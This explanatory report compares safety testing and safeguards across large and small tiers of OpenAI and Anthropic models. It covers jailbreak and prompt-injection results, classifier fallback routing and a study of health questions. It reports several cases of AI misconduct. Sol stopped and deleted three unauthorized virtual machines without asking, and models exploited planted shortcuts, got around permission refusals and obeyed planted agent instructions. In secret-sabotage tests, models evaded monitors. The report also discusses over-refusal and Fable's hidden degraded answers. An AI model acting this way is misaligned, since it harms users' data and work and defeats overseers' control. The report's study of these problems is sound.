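OpenAI also ran fewer tests on Luna and Terra. The most important test it skipped for them was the deployment simulation, which estimates how often ordinary users would receive a forbidden answer. For Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow this use of their data, and had Sol write a new final reply for each. Software then labelled the replies. OpenAI predicted, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from Sol would break its harassment policy. To check the method, it also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the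 results with that model's actual record. The median error was a factor of 1.2.

This test is much closer to everyday use than the hard prompts, and OpenAI ran it only on Sol. Its simulations for misaligned behavior, meaning actions that go against what the user or developer intended, also covered only Sol. From simulations based on its internal coding work, OpenAI predicted that Sol would overstep more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one real case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so without asking it picked three others, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code.

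The evidence on jailbreaks is less clear. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one initially got past Sol's safeguards on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. That result may not apply to Luna, which has fewer safeguards. Four private companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the safeguards, and the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. OpenAI says that passages in the chapter describing these tests apply to all three models unless they name one, but it does not report the outside testers' findings separately for each model.

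On August 3, OpenAI added a description of prompt injection tests on the GPT-5.6 models to the web version of the *GPT-5.6 System Card*. The tests used GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Additions like this show that the evidence on a tier can change after people have started using it.

Later results show that Sol was a poor guide to Luna's behavior as an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two on difficult hacking problems with a planted weakness that offered a forbidden shortcut to the answer. Sol tried to exploit it in 59.6% of cases and Luna in 19.7%. In another test, Sol tried to get around an automated refusal of permission 7.3% of the time and Luna 4.3%. Luna may be less persistent, or it may have missed the opportunity more often. Either way, assuming that Luna would behave like Sol would have meant overestimating the danger in these tests and underestimating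 the danger of overwritten data.

### One name for two versions

A month after the release, the names "Sol" and "Luna" each referred to two models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a supplementary card dated August 6, describes new versions of both for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Codex (OpenAI's coding product) and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. The card distinguishes the versions by month.

The ranking of the models changed in some tests. In July, Sol scored higher than Luna on gore, 70.8% to 58.5%. In August, Luna scored higher on both gore, 86.5% to 76.5%, and sexual content, 97.4% to 91.4%. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the models that way, and it warns against comparing scores from different cards, so it is unclear how much of the reversal comes from the new versions. A statement such as "Luna is weaker than Sol on gore"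 is incomplete without the version and the reasoning setting.

In the August card, OpenAI states that both models resist prompt injection about as well as earlier fast models, but the card's table gives a score only for Sol.

OpenAI's rules for the other tiers have also changed as capabilities grew. According to the *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card*, that model was the first in the fast Instant line that OpenAI treated as High in biology and cybersecurity, and it received matching safeguards. GPT-5.5 Pro runs the flagship with extra parallel computation. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally relies on the flagship's results for Pro, as OpenAI had done with GPT-5, but this time OpenAI also tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could change the risk or the safeguards needed. This policy is more careful, because a setting that makes a model better at mathematics could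 also make it better at designing a weapon.

### GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22. Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High. It can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Sol and Luna are at the High level for both cybersecurity and biology.

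This time, OpenAI published jailbreak results for all three. These are the shares of attacks that each model resisted with its guardrails off:

| Subject of the jailbreak | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

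Severe biology jailbreaks succeeded against Luna 15 times as often as against Astra (27.0% against 1.8%). This is the clearest evidence from a developer that a cheaper model can have much weaker safety training than the flagship in its family. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which explains why GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 10.3% of the same attacks. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to create training data, so training against the same attacker does not fully explain Astra's strong results.

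Without jailbreaks, Astra and GPT-6 Sol both responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology requests, and Luna to 98.5%. Under jailbreak attacks, Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra. Pal also found that plain requests hardly revealed differences in safety among open models. A provider that tested its cheaper tier only on plain requests could easily conclude that it was as safe as the flagship.

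Luna resisted more cybersecurity jailbreaks than Sol, and their 95% intervals do not quite overlap. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. On harmless biology requests, Luna refused 4.2% of the time, Sol 3.6% and Astra 2.2%. These differences are too small for over-refusal to fully explain Luna's higher scores.

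Luna also looked safest, tied with Astra, in a test of whether agents would follow improper instructions from other agents. Researchers gave each model a browsing task and planted the instructions on a message board. In runs where the model found the board, GPT-6 Sol took a forbidden action 11% of the time, and Astra and Luna never did. But Luna found the board in only 76% of its runs, compared with at least 96% for the other models, so part of its good record may come from missing things.

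The protections around the models also differ. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for misaligned behavior, which takes significant computing power. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users flagged as a possible danger. GPT-6 Sol and Luna launched with the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models of the same names, so Luna again has no activation classifiers. Luna therefore has fewer protections, and it is also the model least resistant to biology jailbreaks.

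OpenAI again tested Luna less than Sol. It did not test Luna for Critical biology abilities, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level. It also left Luna out of tests of whether a model can control its written reasoning, which matters for monitors that read that reasoning. It simulated the internal use of GPT-6 Sol but not of Luna. Comparisons with the previous family have also become harder, because OpenAI retired the search and function-calling test on which GPT-5.6 Luna had scored 89.7%. OpenAI said recent models score too close to perfect for the test to tell them apart.

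### Anthropic's Claude models

Anthropic sells its models in size classes, with Haiku the smallest, then Sonnet and Opus, and Mythos at the top. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 covers the model's safeguards, its behavior as an agent and its potential for weapons misuse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims to lower the entry barrier for advanced AI models*, the company released Haiku 4.5 under its AI Safety Level 2, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 had the stricter Level 3. Anthropic also reported that Haiku 4.5 misbehaved significantly less often than either of them. Under Anthropic's system, the best-behaved of the three models can have the lightest protections because the levels depend on what a model could help someone do.

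Sonnet 5, by contrast, showed somewhat more misaligned behavior than the larger Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in an automated audit, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Sonnet 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rated the risk from misaligned behavior as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnets. Neither result supports a general rule about how model size affects misaligned behavior.

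Anthropic often assesses a model by comparing it with a more capable one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 starts from the finding that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Safeguards can also differ between configurations of the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

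The newest family is Claude 5.5, which Anthropic completed with Haiku 5.5 on October 7, 2026. Anthropic (2026) summarizes the tests on its *Transparency Hub*:

| Test | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 81.0% | 85.2% | 84.3% | 66.6% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 79.5% | 79.5% | 82.6% | 58.9% |
| Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts | 1.0% | – | 7.1% | 83.2% |

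Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more harmful tasks than Opus 5.5. The 3.1-point gap on the second test amounts to three or four of its 112 tasks, so the models are best regarded as equal. The increase in refusals of harmful tasks since Haiku 4.5 is much larger than any difference within the new family. Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of permitted security requests, compared with 88.7% for Haiku 4.5, so the increase did not come from refusing more requests of every kind.

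The results differ for prompt injection, where attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 seven times as often as against Opus 5.5. Most of Haiku's remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time. Anthropic recommends Haiku for browser use and as a subagent, a model that does part of a larger agent's work, so Haiku is likely to read many untrusted web pages on behalf of users who chose Opus. Another automated attacker, which Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models, succeeded in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. Anthropic adds protections in its products that these tests leave out, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

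Opus 5.5 was less safe than Haiku 5.5 in a test of secret sabotage, which measured whether a model could complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the monitor could not read the models' reasoning, Opus succeeded 49% of the time and Haiku 6%. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and all three have filters against this. Opus 5.5 also has broader safeguards that restrict biology research with both good and harmful uses. Sonnet 5.5 lacks these broader safeguards because Anthropic judged it much less able to help develop new weapons, although the two models scored almost the same on Anthropic's overall capability index (167.93 for Sonnet 5.5 and 169.12 for Opus 5.5).

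CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with built-in protection against a narrow set of high-risk requests. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* reports that Haiku's cybersecurity safeguards allow more defensive security work than Sonnet 5.5's but still block penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

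The main differences within the three most recent families are these:

| | GPT-5.6 (July) | GPT-6 | Claude 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on both large and small models | Forbidden content, prompt injection, overwritten data, biology and cyber refusals | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, biology and cyber refusals, agent behavior | Harmful agent tasks, prompt injection, secret sabotage, automated weapons tests |
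| Tests that the smallest model did not get | Deployment simulations | Critical biology tests, control of reasoning, deployment simulation | Weapons tests with human experts and participants |
| Safeguards on the larger models only | Activation classifiers (Sol, Terra) | Activation classifiers (Sol); monitoring of tool use for misaligned behavior (Astra) | Broader biology safeguards (Opus); stricter cyber safeguards (Opus, Sonnet) |
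| Main gap with the smaller model worse | Gore: 58.5% safe for Luna, 70.8% for Sol | Severe biology jailbreaks: 73.0% resisted by Luna, 98.2% by Astra | Prompt injection: 7.1% success against Haiku, 1.0% against Opus |
| Main gap with the larger model worse | Long self-harm conversations: 85.6% safe for Sol, 94.7% for Terra | Cyber jailbreaks: 79.8% resisted by Sol, 87.5% by Luna | Secret sabotage: 49% success for Opus, 6% for Haiku |

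### Should safeguards follow capability?

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 described safeguards with "configurations matched to each model's capabilities". Anthropic also matches safeguards to capability. The case for doing so is strongest in cybersecurity. OpenAI asked its GPT-6 models to build working attacks on recently disclosed software flaws. Astra succeeded in 31.5% of the challenges, Sol in 5.5% and Luna in none. A jailbroken Luna would be of little use for building such attacks, but strict blocking would still inconvenience the many people who use it for legitimate security tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, inconvenience harmless users.

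The same argument gives OpenAI much less reason to use lighter safeguards for GPT-6 Luna in biology. Luna and GPT-6 Sol both passed the thresholds on two of OpenAI's four tests for the High level and fell short on the other two. On troubleshooting virology experiments, Luna scored 49.1% and Sol 50.6%, far above the threshold of 31%. On a second test of laboratory troubleshooting, Luna scored 38.6% and Sol 45.3%, against a threshold of 36.4%. Luna is somewhat less capable than Sol, but it also resists fewer biology jailbreaks and has fewer classifiers.

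Matching safeguards to capability also requires the developer to know what the smaller model can do. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities using only automated tests, without human experts or participants, because the model was not among its most capable. This saves effort, and a generally weaker model will usually be weaker in biology too. But on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 outperformed both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not have predicted this from the models' overall capability, though it probably doesn't matter much because Haiku 5.5 had trouble using its predictions to design new sequences.

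The judgement also goes out of date quickly. Haiku 4.5 performed about as well as Sonnet 4, a larger model from earlier the same year, at a third of the price. A year later, Haiku 5.5 needed weapons filters. The developers strengthened the protections on their small models as those models improved, which supports their approach, provided they repeat the assessment with every release.

One argument for uniform protection is that users see a product name and may not know which model is answering. Someone on a free plan has not knowingly accepted weaker safeguards in exchange for free access. The argument from capability also does not apply to harms that require no special ability, such as the threatening message in the earlier example. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction to forward private emails does the same damage whether it runs on Haiku or Opus.

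However, uniform protection can mean either the same safeguards or the same results. With identical classifiers on both models, Luna's users would still get more harmful answers than Astra's, as in the earlier shared-guardrail example. Putting Astra's restrictions on every tier would also block harmless work that the smaller models could do with little risk.

A sensible compromise is to set safeguards by type of harm. Where the harm depends on expert help, developers can reasonably match safeguards to the model's capability, as long as they measure that capability in each field. Where the model needs no expertise to do harm, or where the user is the victim, they should aim for the same failure rate on every tier. Haiku 5.5 would then need stronger protection against prompt injection than Opus 5.5.

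## Deployed systems that send flagged requests to another model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it sent most of the requests that the model's classifiers stopped to another model instead of refusing them. Anthropic judged that Fable could help criminals with hacking and biological research in ways that a search engine could not. At launch, requests on those subjects went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model.

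Sending flagged requests to a weaker model makes sense if the danger comes from the flagship's ability. Someone who wants to use Fable to break into computers gets only Opus's level of skill, while a student whose innocent question looks suspicious still gets a good answer. This reasoning doesn't apply to harms that need no expertise, such as the threatening message in the earlier example.

### What a downward fallback assumes

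Sending a flagged request to a second model reduces the risk only if that model is less able to do the dangerous task. An incident soon after the launch shows that it sometimes isn't. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on Fable on June 12. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the exploit, including the small Haiku 4.5.

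Anthropic took these results as evidence that the bypass was minor. The results also suggest that sending such a request to Opus 4.8 is no safer. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Its general justification is what it calls a safety margin, meaning that the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that someone who gets slightly past them still has not reached anything dangerous.

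The second model also needs safeguards strong enough for the requests it receives. In the earlier example of a tier where one request in 10,000 was harmful, about 87 of every 1,000 flagged requests were harmful. The share of harmful requests would therefore be nearly 900 times as high for a fallback model behind that classifier as for the flagship. If the fallback model complied with 5% of those 87 harmful requests, it would give about four harmful answers. If it refused all 1,000 requests, it would prevent those four answers but turn away 913 harmless requests.

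In Anthropic's launch tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. But the tests ran Fable in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, so they did not measure this remaining risk. In the actual product, an attacker would have received any help Opus 4.8 provided. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on Opus's safeguards, which Anthropic describes as "strong safeguards of its own" on a help page quoted by Constellation Research.

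### One request through Anthropic's system

Suppose a company's software asks Fable 5 whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the company's own login page. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes what happens if the company has switched on the default fallback:

1. A classifier stops the request and assigns it a category, in this case "cyber". Other categories cover biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and remaining kinds of harm.
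2. The system runs the same request on the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. A developer can instead list up to three models, which the system tries in order.
3. The second model answers, unless its own safeguards also stop the request.
4. The response names the model that answered. A marker shows which model declined and the category.
5. For about an hour, later requests in the conversation usually go straight to the second model, because the first would probably decline again.

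Responses in the last step have no marker because no model has declined anything, but they still name the model that wrote them. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the refusal instead of an answer, so heavy traffic does not weaken the safeguard.

Developers who don't turn on fallback get only a refusal. Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's own apps, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Users see a notice, and the app stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless they switch back. The classifiers also check files, search results and other material the model reads, so a web page can cause a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

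Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that if a subagent's request triggers the classifier and falls back to Opus, the other agents stay on Fable. The final report can then combine work from both models.

A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. If the user is watching the text appear, the part already on the screen stays there, and the second model continues from it without seeing the first model's private reasoning. If the software was waiting for a complete answer, the system drops the partial text and the second model starts again. Continuing avoids an abrupt break, but it weakens the case for falling back to a less capable model, because the more capable model still wrote part of the answer. Starting again avoids this problem because the second model writes the whole answer.

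The recommended model depends on the subject:

| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5 at launch | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology | Opus 4.8 | no fallback | Opus 5 |
| Development of leading AI models | weaker answer, without notice | no fallback | Opus 5 |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Opus 4.8 | blocked | blocked |

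Opus 5 answers biology requests that Opus 5.5 is not allowed to answer, but it sends flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore judges separately for each subject which model is less capable, as the reasoning for falling back to a less capable model requires.

Anthropic no longer recommends falling back to another model when a request is flagged for trying to extract a model's reasoning, and tells developers to change the prompt instead. People can use that reasoning to train a competing model, and Opus 4.8's reasoning would probably be useful for this too, so switching to it would not remove the harm.

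Haiku 5.5 has classifiers but no automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers, so developers who want a retry must write it themselves or use Anthropic's software library, which tries the models they list. The guide covers retries on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, both more capable than Haiku. The safety of a retry on either model depends entirely on that larger model's classifiers and training.

### The safeguard that users could not see

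Within hours of Fable's release, AI researchers began to object to a passage in its 319-page system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with requests about developing leading AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, gives building training infrastructure and designing AI chips as examples of such requests. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company did not want to speed up those most willing to break the ban.

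In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use filters that notify people when they trigger, even if they are frustrating, but called the hidden safeguard the damaging part. Others objected to the restriction itself. Goldman reports that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI told his followers that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly.

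Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day and apologized. It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for hacking and biology already did. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. The company said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and so catch fewer harmless requests. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

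Hiding a safeguard may well make it harder to probe, but it also prevents outsiders from evaluating the product properly. A tester who got poor code for a training system could not have known whether Fable lacked the skill or the safeguard had degraded its answer. An engineer might even have used the code. With a visible fallback, both know that Opus wrote the answer and can judge it accordingly.

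### How much use falls back

At launch, Anthropic said Fable's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The share of requests can be quite different. Suppose every session has 20 requests, and the classifier stops the eleventh request in 5% of sessions. The classifier then stops 0.25% of all requests, but Opus answers 2.5% of all requests if those conversations stay on Opus.

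The 5% figure applies to the original safeguards. The cyber classifier that Anthropic added for the July relaunch flags more harmless requests during routine coding, while a later change made the biology classifier flag fewer harmless requests. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic says only that most requests do not trigger a fallback.

An average over all uses can also hide a high rate in one field. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, tested this during the four days before Anthropic withdrew Fable. They took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order from HealthSearchQA, a public set of 3,173 health questions that people ask search engines. They entered each question once, in a new chat with default settings. Two reviewers recorded whether a fallback notice appeared before the answer. They agreed on 94.8% of responses, and a third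 reviewer settled the rest.

Fable passed 243 of the 500 questions to Opus 4.8, or 48.6% (95% interval 44.2% to 53.0%). It answered 236 in full. In the remaining 21 cases, it began an answer and a safety notice cut it off. The rate of fallback varied widely with the topic and the type of question:

| | Questions sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| **Topic** | |
| Cancer | 32 of 36 (89%) |
| Reproductive health and pregnancy | 23 of 29 (79%) |
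| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Other or general | 95 of 223 (43%) |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Mental and behavioral health | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| **Type of question** | |
| Prognosis or severity | 101 of 160 (63%) |
| Definition | 137 of 276 (50%) |
| Diagnosis | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Treatment | 0 of 21 (0%) |

Some topics have so few questions that their order is uncertain, but the overall differences are too large to be due to chance. Fable sent Opus 21 of the 22 questions containing the word "survive" and 27 of the 30 containing "cancer". It answered "Can high blood pressure cause blue lips?" itself but sent the same question about low blood pressure to Opus.

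The published version of *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* withdraws an earlier abstract's claim that the classifier reacted to medical words instead of dangerous intentions. It does so because nobody had independently checked that the questions were harmless, and because wording and topic vary together. For example, a question about treatment rarely contains the name of a disease. To separate the effects of wording and topic, researchers would have to reword the same question and submit it again.

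Much of the 48.6% was also deliberate. Anthropic had announced that Fable would fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry, and questions about cancer fall under biology. The study therefore measures the policy's effect on people with health questions more than the classifier's errors. The 48.6% is not directly comparable to the 5% figure, which counts sessions across every kind of use.

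Adiniaev and colleagues gave the same questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refuses instead of switching models. Gemini answered 90% of the questions that Fable had sent to another model. It declined 95 of the 500 questions, and Fable had sent only 25 of those to another model. The two companies' safeguards evidently differed in which health questions they stopped.

Taking the questions alphabetically overrepresented questions about prognosis, but reweighting the sample to match the full collection changed the rate only slightly, to between 47.5% and 48.8%. A more serious limit is that the researchers did not record what Opus 4.8 did with the questions, so the study measured how often people lost access to Fable's answer but not whether they got a worse answer or none at all.

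### Narrowing the biology classifier

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to let more harmless requests through. It first rewrote the classifier's constitution, with advice from experts, to describe in detail which harmless uses are exempt. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests across its products. Fable now answers most questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5, because the answers could be used for either medicine or an attack.

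If the same reduction applied to the 500 health questions, about 7% would fall back instead of 48.6%. The true rate could be lower, since Anthropic aimed the change at questions like these. But a classifier that flags fewer requests can also miss more of the ones it should stop. Anthropic checked that the new version still "generally" stops harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses. The 85% reduction is therefore good evidence that the new version causes fewer interruptions, but not that it is as safe as the old one.

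### Moving sensitive conversations up

OpenAI has routed flagged requests both to more capable models and to less capable ones. In September 2025, it announced that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. It chose reasoning models because they apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). A careless reply could harm someone in distress, so the provider wants its most careful model to answer, and the model's extra ability helps.

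Later that month, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, described a test that also covered "sensitive and emotional topics". He wrote that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that users who did not ask could easily miss the switch. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner could get a reply from a different model in the middle of a personal conversation.

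OpenAI soon began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to the fast GPT-5 Instant instead, TMCnet's *GPT-5 Instant Expands Support for Sensitive Conversations* reports. It had updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that unsatisfactory responses to distress fell by 65% to 80%. After the update, the company considered Instant as good as GPT-5 Thinking on such questions, according to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*. These are OpenAI's own judgements, but they show how quickly training can change which model is safer. In the GPT-5.6 family, the flagship did worst of the three models in long conversations about self-harm, so a rule that always moved such users up to the flagship would have sent them to the wrong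 model.

### Letting users retry on a weaker model

To guard against hacking, OpenAI initially used classifiers that automatically rerouted suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that this could affect legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. At first, OpenAI notified users of the switch only in a test version of one programming tool. The checks mostly applied to whole accounts, although OpenAI planned to move to checks on single requests.

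With GPT-5.6, OpenAI lets the user decide whether to switch models. When Sol or Terra produces something that may be dangerous, the system can pause the answer while a larger reasoning model reviews it. The user can wait or, where the option appears, retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, which does not use this extra check. OpenAI promises that the system never switches models without telling the user. After many suspicious requests, the extra checks can temporarily apply to everything the account sends to Sol and Terra, even requests unrelated to hacking or biology. Users can then retry on Luna to avoid delays on ordinary work.

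Anyone whose request triggers the check can retry with Luna before the review finishes, including someone with bad intentions. This is safe only if Luna's limited ability and remaining safeguards are enough, which is plausible for advanced hacking but less convincing for biology, where OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models as High and Luna had the fewest classifiers. Choosing a fallback model for each subject, as Anthropic does, fits this reasoning better than using one cheap model for every subject.

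### What users gain and lose

For a short health question, the loss from a visible switch is probably small, because Opus 4.8 was among the best models available when Fable came out. The loss grows with the length of the task, since Anthropic found that Fable's lead over its other models was largest on long, complex work. A biologist who depends on Fable for weeks of drug research loses much more than a patient who asks what a blood test means. The most worrying outcome for patients is an answer that stops halfway, as 21 answers did in the health study, because the missing half may contain the warning.

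False alarms can also cost users money. In June, Anthropic did not charge for a request that a classifier stopped before any answer appeared. It now charges for such refusals in biology, AI development and reasoning extraction, to make it more expensive to keep trying to get past the classifiers. Someone whose harmless biology request is refused and sent to a second model pays for both the refusal and the second model's answer. Anthropic says that false alarms are rare in these categories, which implies that they are more common in hacking, where it does not charge.

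Users can turn off automatic switching in Anthropic's apps. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to reword it or try another model. Both companies also offer verified professionals access with fewer restrictions. These programs suit hospitals and security companies better than students and independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate. Anthropic's life sciences program accepts organizations, and its cybersecurity program does not yet include Opus 5.5.

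## What it takes to assure every tier

A provider that wants to show that its product is safe should test a serving configuration, which is everything that determines the answer to a request: the model version and its precision, the reasoning effort, the system prompt, the tools, the guardrails and the routing policy. A model's name is not specific enough, because one name can cover two versions, as "GPT-5.6 Sol" did in August 2026, and a fallback can pass a request to a different model. Even a single model can behave differently after quantization, with fewer experts per token, or at another reasoning setting.

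The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) recognizes that one model can have many versions with different tools or safeguards, and it uses the word "model" for whichever version is relevant. Developers who sign the code also agree to consider the surrounding software and the computing power available when the model answers, because both can change how well a safeguard works.

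A provider with several tiers has to support four claims about them:

- Every tier meets a stated limit, such as one harmful answer per 10,000 harmful prompts.
- The guardrails work on every tier. This requires a test of each classifier together with the model it protects, and a check that the classifier is switched on.
- Nobody can escape the safeguards by switching models. Testers need to try everything a user could do, such as picking a tier from the menu, using up an allowance, or retrying a blocked request elsewhere.
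- Any change that could affect safety leads to new tests. The provider needs a written list of such changes, including new weights, lower precision, a different classifier threshold and a new default reasoning setting.

If every tier meets the limit on its own, the claim about switching becomes much easier to support, because no choice of tier gives an attacker better odds than the limit allows. The provider can also change its router without retesting each tier. However, someone can still try the same prompt on every tier, and tests of single tiers still miss harm that comes from combining models.

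### How many tests a limit requires

Suppose a configuration gives a harmful answer to each harmful prompt with probability p. The chance that it gets through n independent prompts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

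After n trials without a failure, the provider can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 such trials. A product with three models, four effort levels and two guardrail settings has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 configurations, so testing each one separately takes about 720,000 trials.

Even a very safe product would probably fail this test. If every configuration failed once in 100,000 prompts, a tenth of the limit, each would have a 74% chance of a clean run, but the chance of 24 clean runs would be less than one in a thousand. At one failure in a million, the chance of 24 clean runs would be only 49%. A provider should therefore plan for a few failures. With one failure, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so each configuration needs 47,000 trials. With two, it rises to 6.3/n, and each needs 63,000. The provider has to choose the number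 of trials in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good would make the stated confidence too high.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real misuse. Thirty thousand rewordings of 100 prompts provide far less evidence than 30,000 different prompts. If the judge misses a fifth of the harmful answers, the provider needs 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000. Random prompts, however many, can't limit what a skilled attacker might find by searching, so the provider also needs to run attack campaigns.

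### Which evidence configurations can share

A provider can avoid many of the 720,000 trials if it first shows that some configurations are no worse than others.

The guardrail settings are the simplest case. If a guardrail can only block answers, turning it on cannot increase the number of harmful ones. A model that meets the limit without the guardrail therefore also meets it with the guardrail, so testing only the first setting halves the number of trials to 360,000. This reasoning fails if the guardrail passes blocked requests to a second model, which may answer them. The shortcut also doesn't help when a model meets the limit only with the guardrail on, as may be true of a cheap tier with weak safety training.

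A provider needs evidence before choosing which effort levels to test in full. It cannot assume that more effort helps, because in the tests described earlier, reasoning made Grok much safer and Qwen3-32B less safe. It could compare the four levels on difficult jailbreaks, where failures are common enough to count, and then run the full test only on each model's worst level. Together with the saving on guardrails, that would leave three configurations and 90,000 trials. This approach works only if the level that does worst on difficult jailbreaks also does worst on the prompts that the limit covers.

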